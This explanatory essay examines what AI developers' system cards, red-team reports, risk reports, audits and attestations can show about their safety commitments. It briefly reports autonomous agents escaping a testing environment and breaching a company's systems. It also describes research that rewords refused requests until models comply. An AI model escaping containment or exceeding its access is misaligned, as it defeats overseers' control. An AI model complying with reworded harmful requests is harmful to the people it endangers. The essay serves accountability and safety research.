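# Evidence for AI companies' safety commitments: what published tests, red-team reports and audits can establish

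## Commitments, claims and evidence: the basic terms

Companies that develop large AI models make public promises about how they will build, test and secure them. For example, a developer may promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, or delete customers' data. The company itself holds most of the information needed to check whether it keeps such promises. Developers have therefore begun to publish documents meant to show that they do, such as test results, accounts of attempted attacks, risk assessments and security certificates. Outside assessors now check some of this material, and laws in California and the European Union require parts of it.

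A typical promise appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the maker of ChatGPT explains how it manages the most severe risks from its models. Before deployment, according to the company, models within the framework's scope "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations". These are tests meant to indicate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk in areas such as cyberattack or biological weapons. A stranger who wanted to believe this would need to know at least the following:

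- OpenAI ran the tests on every model in scope, with no exceptions.
- The tests finished before the release.
- The model that customers received is the one that the testers examined.
- The testers tried hard enough to bring out the most the model can do, an effort that specialists call elicitation.
- OpenAI had fixed in advance the scores that would signal danger, and it acted on the results.

OpenAI's promise is a *commitment*, meaning a public promise by an AI company about what it or its system will or will not do. Each line in the list is a *claim*, a statement of fact that must be true if the company is keeping the commitment. An *artefact* is a document, dataset, program or certificate that someone offers as evidence for a claim. A dated log of test runs would be an artefact for the claim about timing, but it would not support the claim about elicitation. Supporting that claim requires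 a description of the testers' methods or, better, an attempt by somebody else to elicit more capability from the model. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

An argument has to connect the artefact to the claim. Auditors of safety-critical systems already write out this argument in a format called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, and the problem is often in the argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct about the thing examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might show that a developer's flagship chatbot is well controlled but not examine a riskier internal model. Or the developer might loosen a filter after the test, so that an accurate result no longer describes the product.

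Some sentences that look like commitments generate no claims. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", but no fact could show that it had failed to keep its word, because "may" does not require it to do anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explicitly distinguishes commitments from goals in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks. The policy describes the targets in Anthropic's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which the company will grade itself.

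### The main artefacts

The most familiar artefact is the system card, also called a model card or model report, in which the developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The developer usually publishes it when the model launches. Anyone can read it, but Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that system cards often left out details about methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators involved.

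A test suite is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule and the software to run them. Developers, universities and specialist evaluators build them. Anyone can rerun a published suite on a model they can query. A developer can also train a model on a published suite, so some evaluators keep a held-out test that the developer never sees.

A red-team report records what people or programs found when they tried to make a system fail. The practice comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. Company staff or hired specialists do the work. The developer receives the full findings, and outsiders commonly get a summary in the system card. The main result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour within a stated number of tries.

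A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, independently of model launches. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It discusses how they could cause catastrophe, the evidence on their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic redacts some information from the public version and gives the full text to at least 200 employees.

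An audit report gives the findings of an outside auditor who has compared a company's records, systems and statements with the facts or with a standard. Brundage and colleagues want such a report to state its scope, its reasoning, how much confidence it supports and the conditions under which its conclusions stay valid. They envisage the full report going to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shortened version going to everyone else. In January 2026 they judged that this rigorous kind of auditing did not yet exist for leading AI companies. The closest examples they cited included a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They placed such work at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

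Certificates are an older and narrower form of evidence. An outside body issues one after checking an organisation against a published standard, such as ISO 27001 for managing information security. OpenAI cites that certificate together with SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm examines whether security controls worked over a period of months. The usual readers are business customers. Both documents cover a company's security routines, so they provide no evidence about whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

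An attestation is a signed or cryptographic statement that a particular program or model ran on particular inputs. Hardware can produce it, and a customer's or auditor's software can check it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how this could work for model tests. The model would run inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and the hardware would confirm that the code and weights under test match those in deployment. They also warn that existing chips might not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

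### Who gathered the evidence

How much weight a piece of evidence deserves depends partly on who produced it. Self-published evidence comes from a company that designed the test, ran it and chose which results to release. The company's staff have the advantage of knowing the system better than anyone, but they work for a business that wants to launch it.

Companies often choose their own outside reviewers, which removes some of the conflict of interest but leaves the company in charge of the terms. The terms were tight in a 2026 investigation of autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices.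 They had seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Anthropic's written rules for reviewers of its risk reports are looser on publication, allowing them to publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic selects them, subject to the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic must commission a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and has had important content redacted.

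Other evidence reaches the public without the company's help. Researchers can buy access to a product as ordinary customers, test it, and publish their findings without the company's approval. They can also work from documents, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about itself. The companies didn't control the scores, but they supplied all the evidence, and a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it scored zero on that point. A reader should therefore check whether the evidence is independent as well as whether the judge is.

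### Access levels

An assessor's access level is how much the assessor may see. The usual terms for access levels come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Three technical terms help in reading the paper. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, its *activations* are the values it computes while handling an input, and its *gradients* measure how its output would change if one of the weights changed slightly.

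| Access level | What the assessor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Test suites, manual red teaming, attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's inner mechanisms, retraining to expose dormant abilities |
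| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on the developer's methods and data, better-aimed tests |

The last row, access to internal documents, is separate from the levels of model access above it. An assessor with all the weights but no documents could test the model exhaustively and still not know whether the company ran its own tests before launch. Internal records therefore matter more than weights for checking OpenAI's promise about testing. Brundage and colleagues accordingly extend what an auditor might have access to, adding board minutes, logs of computing use, emails about escalated problems, and interviews with staff.

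*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because answers from the actual system are concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that such queries are useful but argue that they are not enough. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

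The time evaluators are given also matters. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also propose three levels that combine access and information: AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

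Researchers still define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues say a black-box tester may sometimes read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, whereas Brundage and colleagues class this as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, unlike Casper and colleagues. A list of what the assessor saw is therefore more useful than the label. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

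### From model cards to risk reports

The practice of publishing such documents began on a small scale. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that developers attach a short, standard description to each trained model so that buyers, regulators and other developers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The template had nine sections, including metrics, training data and ethical considerations, but did not cover dangerous capabilities. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

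By 2020, more than 80 organisations, including companies, had issued ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem with the idea of verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. It pointed out that aircraft passengers trust the laws, institutions and engineering norms around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. The paper, written by authors from some thirty institutions including OpenAI, recommended ten ways to build something similar for AI. These included institutional measures, such as third-party audits, red teaming and rewards for people who report flaws, as well as software measures, such as audit trails, and secure hardware. The paper also cautioned that some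 important claims cannot be verified and that verification alone does not give a company a reason to behave well, both of which remain true.

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on capabilities and safety, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without having any models it applied to. The September version instead used each signatory's own best model as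 the benchmark. Neither round included a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues later gave the companies an average score of 53 percent, but they first had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no questions.

Companies then began to write their own frameworks. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Some of these commitments have since acquired legal force. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code.

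Anthropic introduced periodic risk reports in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, and narrowed its promises in the same revision. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a commitment must first establish which version was in force at the time.

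## Why companies publish evidence about their own safety

A business that buys access to an AI model can check its price and speed, but it can't see whether the model would help someone build a weapon or whether thieves could copy the weights. Even years of trouble-free use wouldn't show that the model is safe, because the customer may never have typed the input that triggers a failure. Economists call such a product a credence good. Car repair is a standard example, since a driver whose car runs well afterwards still can't tell whether it needed the new part. How the developer built the model is even harder to see. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that querying a model will never reveal whether people agreed to have their data used in training.

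Buyers therefore depend on what sellers tell them. Any developer can write that it takes safety seriously, whether or not it does. A developer that publishes its model's score on a public test takes more of a risk, because a stranger can rerun the test and expose a false figure. A statement is informative if it would be harder or riskier to make falsely than truthfully. Expense alone does not ensure this, because a careless company can pay for a 200-page report as easily as a careful one.

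### The disclosure argument

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may have little choice but to do so, even if no law requires it. Suppose that different firms' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score, but buyers know only the range and pay according to the safety they expect. A firm can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one.

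If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50. A firm at 80 would then gain 30 by publishing, and every firm above 50 would gain something. Once those firms have published, buyers know that a silent firm lies between 0 and 50, so they pay it 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish too, and this repeats until buyers assume that any silent firm is at 0.

Now let publication cost 10, to cover the testing, the staff time and whatever rivals learn from the document. A firm publishes only if its number minus 10 exceeds what buyers pay for silence. The unravelling begins as before but stops part of the way down:

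| Round | Price of silence, free disclosure | Firms that publish | Price of silence, disclosure costs 10 | Firms that publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | above 50 | 50 | above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | above 25 | 30 | above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | above 12.5 | 20 | above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | above 6.25 | 15 | above 25 |
| Limit | 0 | all above 0 | 10 | above 20 |

The limit also follows from one equation. Let *t* be the quality of a firm that does equally well by publishing or staying silent. It receives *t* − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, it receives the average quality of silent firms, which range from 0 to *t*, so it receives *t*/2. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20. Firms below 20 stay silent and receive 10 each. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no firm would publish.

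If buyers cannot check the numbers, every firm claims 100, because the claim is free and would earn the firm 100 if buyers believed it. Buyers learn nothing from these claims and pay every firm 50, which is 40 too little for a firm at 90 and 40 too much for a firm at 10. All firms are paid the same, so none earns more by spending money on safety.

The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the unravelling also requires buyers to know that the firm has a test result. Suppose that disclosure is free but a random half of the firms have never run the test, and buyers can't tell which. The silent group then contains the untested firms, worth 50 on average, and the tested firms below *t*, worth *t*/2 on average. Setting the average value of the whole group equal to *t* gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. Tested firms worth less than that can stay silent and be valued at about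 41. AI developers do leave important tests undone. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that none of nine leading companies ran human uplift trials on the flagship model it covered. These trials measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task.

Most AI safety documents are closest to the case in which buyers cannot check the claims. The institute admits it could not independently verify the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful. Scores on public tests are an exception, at least for models that outsiders can query. False statements also carry some risk, because employees may leak the truth and investors can sue a listed company that has misled them. That risk may be why developers do not all claim 100. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in February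 2026 that it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk from its models was low.

One pattern in the index resembles the case of costly disclosure. The institute sent all nine companies a survey about practices they had not made public. Five answered, and the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) ranked in the bottom four places. But the index gives credit for answering the survey and for disclosure in general, so not answering directly lowered their grades. The ranking therefore can't show that these four companies were hiding worse practices.

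### Motives for publishing

Companies want to attract recruits as well as customers, a motive that Anthropic's chief executive describes unusually plainly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in how his company is seen. Still, AI researchers are better able than most readers to spot a safety document with little substance, so trying to mislead them is riskier.

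Amodei says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Business buyers ask suppliers for security certificates, and OpenAI advertises the ones it holds. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the institute's grades to business readers as a matter of vendor governance. Mistral, which came last, replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its models' weights are open, so enterprises can build in the safety controls they need. These examples show that companies use safety in selling, but not that a customer ever chose a supplier because of a system card or risk report.

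Investors are a newer audience for this evidence. On 30 November 2026, shortly after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. The shares opened about 7 percent higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise suggests that a company can announce a delay of this kind without scaring investors, though it does not prove that Anthropic had them in mind.

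Companies publish some of this evidence because the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Companies may also publish in the hope of heading off stricter rules. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, makes this accusation in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*. She says technology companies expect regulation and support certain measures to pre-empt bolder reform. As evidence, she cites OpenAI's habit of calling for rules on future or especially powerful models, which would leave out the products it already sells. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) describes talks in September 2026 between Anthropic,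 Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test models before release, and reports that OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress to make outside evaluators compulsory. These events fit Myers West's account but do not prove it, since a company might support such a bill because it wants binding rules or because it fears worse ones.

In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the original policy would prompt rivals to write similar ones and eventually inform laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic says it also wanted to put pressure on itself, and that the policy pushed its fast-growing staff to build important safeguards sooner by making them a condition of launching a model.

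Finally, publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay people who find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. A developer gains only if it would rather hear about a flaw from a researcher than from an attacker, so the motive is strongest for flaws it can fix.

### Reasons to withhold

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting its risk reports: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Public safety is the easiest to defend. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model could learn how from a full account of the method testers used to get it to explain a step in making a pathogen. Trade secrets matter most where a report describes how the developer trained the model. Shen and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models often keep their training data secret, and that sharing it may conflict with their business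 interests.

A published test showing that a company knew of a weakness would also help people suing the company. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots, including one that accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards over time. A published test is also easier to game.

A company with a bad result can also give any of these reasons for withholding it. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result, so they can't conclude the worst. The disclosure argument relies on readers drawing that conclusion, because it is what pushes companies to publish.

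Commitments can discourage disclosure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the company's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability would have required Anthropic to introduce very expensive safeguards or even stop development. This gave it a reason not to make the declaration. Anthropic itself used this argument in favour of changing the policy.

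### Commitments that companies weakened

By mid-2026, several companies had rewritten their promises to stop developing a model that has become too dangerous. Such promises look like serious commitments because a company loses sales if it keeps one and its reputation if it breaks one, but these companies took a third option by changing the terms.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on the Future of Life Institute's index, for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. Reviewers said that OpenAI's revised framework let it adjust its requirements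 according to what competitors did, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions.

Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its panellists share its worries. Their backgrounds may well have affected the grades, because each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The finding about pauses is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

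Anthropic's case is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Besides the argument that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that risk was low but did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
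- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning. They think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a commitment it would not honor, and they note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. But they worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will lower their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

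The old promise was weaker than it sounded. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

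These facts count against treating a pause pledge as a costly signal. In September 2023, the thresholds that might have forced Anthropic to pause were still some way off, and its policy left most of the safeguards beyond them undefined. A company with no intention of pausing could have signed the same text and given up little. The pledge would have become informative if Anthropic had later kept it when that required a sacrifice, but Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels.

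The policy did have an effect at a lower level. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it introduced its stricter safeguards for the relevant models. The company says it could do this at reasonable cost. The record so far suggests that companies keep such commitments when they can afford to. That is of some value to a customer, but it is a weaker assurance than the original wording offered.

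The change hurt Anthropic's reputation only mildly. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet the panel gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine for its safety framework, and its overall grade was unchanged from the previous winter. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

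Actions that cost money are better evidence than pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company indifferent to those uses would have had little reason to give up the contract. The refusal is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to permit, but it doesn't show how well the company tracks what customers do. When interviewers later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a deadly military strike, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

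The November delay is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks on its next model and was moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work, which are real sacrifices. But the share price rose, so a less careful company might now expect to be rewarded for a similar announcement. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself would try waiting 14 days.

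Press accounts differ even on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan reports that the company pushed back the model's training, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model itself. The difference affects whether outsiders can check the promise. They can see when a model goes on sale, and could compare that date with a schedule published in advance, but only the company and people it gives access can see when a training run begins.

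## What makes a commitment checkable, and how many published claims are

A promise to delay a model is easy to check if the company names the model, the old release date and the new one. Most safety promises would need more rewriting to be checkable. System cards contain many sentences like this invented one: "Our assistant is designed to respond safely to people who ask for help with violence or self-harm." No answer from the assistant could prove it false, because "designed to" describes an intention, "safely" has no definition, and "our assistant" covers every version the company will ever sell.

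### From promise to checkable claim

The company would have to supply seven details to make the promise refutable. The entry below shows one way to do this, using an invented test and figures.

| Element | Finished entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The assistant does not give usable help with violence or self-harm. An answer that starts with a refusal and then gives the information counts as help. |
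| Model version | The snapshot dated 2 November 2026, with the company's standard filters switched on |
| Range of uses | Single written requests in English. Long conversations, images and models retrained by customers are excluded. |
| Threshold | Usable help in at most 20 of 2,000 answers (1 percent) |
| Named test | Version 1.0 of a public set of 2,000 harmful requests, each sent once. Three people read every answer and the majority decides. |
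| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or the day the company changes the model or its filters, if that is sooner |
| Consequence of failure | The company publishes the result within 14 days and accepts no new customers for this version. |

If a university team runs the test in January 2027 and its readers find usable help in 31 answers, the claim is false and the company must turn new customers away. Finding it in 12 would not refute the claim. A harmful answer fifty messages into a conversation would not count against it either, because the entry covers only single requests. That exclusion would matter to a customer whose users chat for hours, and the original promise did not mention it.

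The threshold and the choice of grader can decide the result. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They used software to reword 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, into 1,836 variants. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original requests. Automated graders then flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. Three researchers read those cases and confirmed only 19. In most of the others, either the rewording had changed what the request meant or the model had not really complied.

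Human reviewers confirmed that Claude complied with 8 of about 1,800 variants of requests it had originally refused, and GPT-5.5 with 11 of about 1,600. These rates, roughly 0.4 and 0.7 percent, would meet a 1 percent threshold but break a promise never to comply. By the automated graders' count, the rates would be 7 and 11 percent. The human-confirmed rates are minimums, because nobody read the answers that the automated graders had passed.

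Disputes can also arise when a company doesn't specify which uses its claim covers. Anthropic wrote in its system card that Claude "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", in a passage about one test of bias in question answering. When Claude listed ethnic slurs in reply to a reworded request, Moshood and colleagues counted this as a counterexample. Anthropic could fairly answer that the sentence was about the bias test, though a reader could fairly object that Anthropic didn't say so in the sentence.

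The version matters because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024. Only five of the nine providers they examined documented how to request a fixed version. An expiry date matters too, because new methods of attack can make an old result irrelevant even if the model stays the same.

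Companies often leave out the threshold and the consequence. The Future of Life Institute found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve such frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. It also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could therefore avoid much of the vagueness by adopting better commitments that their competitors have already written.

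*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers confidentially show reviewers any evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Researchers who can't do that could still report what they observed, but they could not use it to conclude that a model was below a danger threshold. The proposal concerns papers at a machine-learning conference, but a system card could follow the same rule.

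### The argument that links a result to a claim

Passing the test would not show that the assistant is safe for people in crisis. The company would need a safety case to show that. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

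Many safety cases use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence format. The author begins with a top-level claim and either breaks it into smaller claims or supports it directly with evidence. In both cases an argument has to explain why the lower level is enough to justify the upper one. If the smaller claims do not logically imply the larger one, the author must add a further claim explaining why they are adequate, a rule set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). For the invented assistant, the chain might run as follows:

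- **Claim:** Releasing the assistant will not noticeably increase self-harm among its users.
- **Smaller claim:** The assistant rarely gives usable help with self-harm.
- **Evidence:** Readers found usable help in 12 of 2,000 answers.
- **Argument from the evidence to the smaller claim:** The 2,000 requests resemble what real users type, and the readers could recognise usable help.
- **Argument from the smaller claim to the top one:** Usable instructions are the main way in which the assistant could cause self-harm.

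The last line is the weakest because a chatbot might also do harm by encouraging despair over several weeks without ever giving instructions, and the test result provides no evidence about that kind of harm.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts objections by the part of the case they challenge. A rebutting objection gives evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a user who received instructions. An undermining objection challenges the evidence, perhaps by showing that the readers misjudged some answers. An undercutting objection challenges whether the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim, as with the point about despair. Critics can make an undercutting objection only if they know how the company reasoned, so leaving out the argument protects its weakest step from criticism.

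In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI developers, found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not include the test results that would count as dangerous. His critique, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, covers tests of whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and did so well on the other that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted. OpenAI did not explain why these results left o3 below the danger threshold, or what result would have put it above. An OpenAI system also solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI did not state what score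 would be worrying. DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, but it did not publish its thresholds either.

Stein-Perlman also criticized the evidence itself, because the companies' testers had often failed to get the models to show what they could do. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic had noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google DeepMind raised one of its scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the result on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent.

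He calls these elicitation examples cherry-picked, so they can't show how common the problem is. The criticism of the missing arguments is more systematic, since it covers both kinds of threat at all three companies. It applies only to what the companies published, and their staff may have had sound reasons that they kept internal. But outsiders have no basis for accepting a public report's conclusion if the report omits those reasons.

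### Which evidence fits which claim

The right evidence depends on the kind of claim. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, distinguishes nine kinds by their role in a safety document, such as claims about safeguards or monitoring. Five are enough for choosing evidence:

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence that fits | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
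| A capability is present | The model can find a known flaw in a given program. | A demonstration that others can repeat, with the version and settings stated | Repeated failure under the same settings |
| A failure rate is below a bound | The assistant gives usable help in at most 1 percent of cases. | A large sample from the stated range of uses, with a scoring rule | More failures than the bound allows |
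| A property is absent | The model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. | Determined attempts to find the property, and an argument that they would have succeeded if it were there | One confirmed instance |
| A process was followed | The company tested every model before release. | Dated test logs, release records and interviews with staff | One model released before its tests had finished |
| An organisation behaves in a certain way | Only staff who need the model's weights can reach them. | Access records and audits covering a period of months | A record of someone else gaining access |

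Many of the most important safety claims are claims that something is absent. These are the hardest to support, because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak. For example, to check a claim that an outside red team found no dangerous help with weapons above a given threshold, readers need at least the testers' protocol, the scope of the test, the threshold, and the reason for choosing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold.

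Prompting the model can help check the first three types of claim, but it is little use for claims about a process or an organisation. Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in the parts of the two system cards that dealt with self-harm, violence and bias, and judged that prompts could test 29 of them (20 of 31 for Claude and 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5). Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned hidden behaviour or a testing process that outsiders could not repeat, 6 concerned one component in isolation, and 3 were claims that no prompt could settle. An auditor with access to internal records might be able to check many of these 27, so the number of checkable claims may be higher than 29.

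A testable claim can be checked only with a test that covers it. SORRY-Bench contained a relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29 claims, although the researchers had chosen prompts on the same three subjects. A developer could therefore publish an excellent score on a self-harm test without having tested the claims its system card makes about self-harm.

AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, pairs principles with evidence in this way. It combines a testing framework with a software toolkit. The framework has 11 principles, but the original software could test a model for only three of them: fairness, robustness and explainability, meaning how well people can understand what drives the model's outputs. For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers questions about its procedures and points to documents that support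 the answers. For example, a company might support a claim about accountability with a record of who approved the system.

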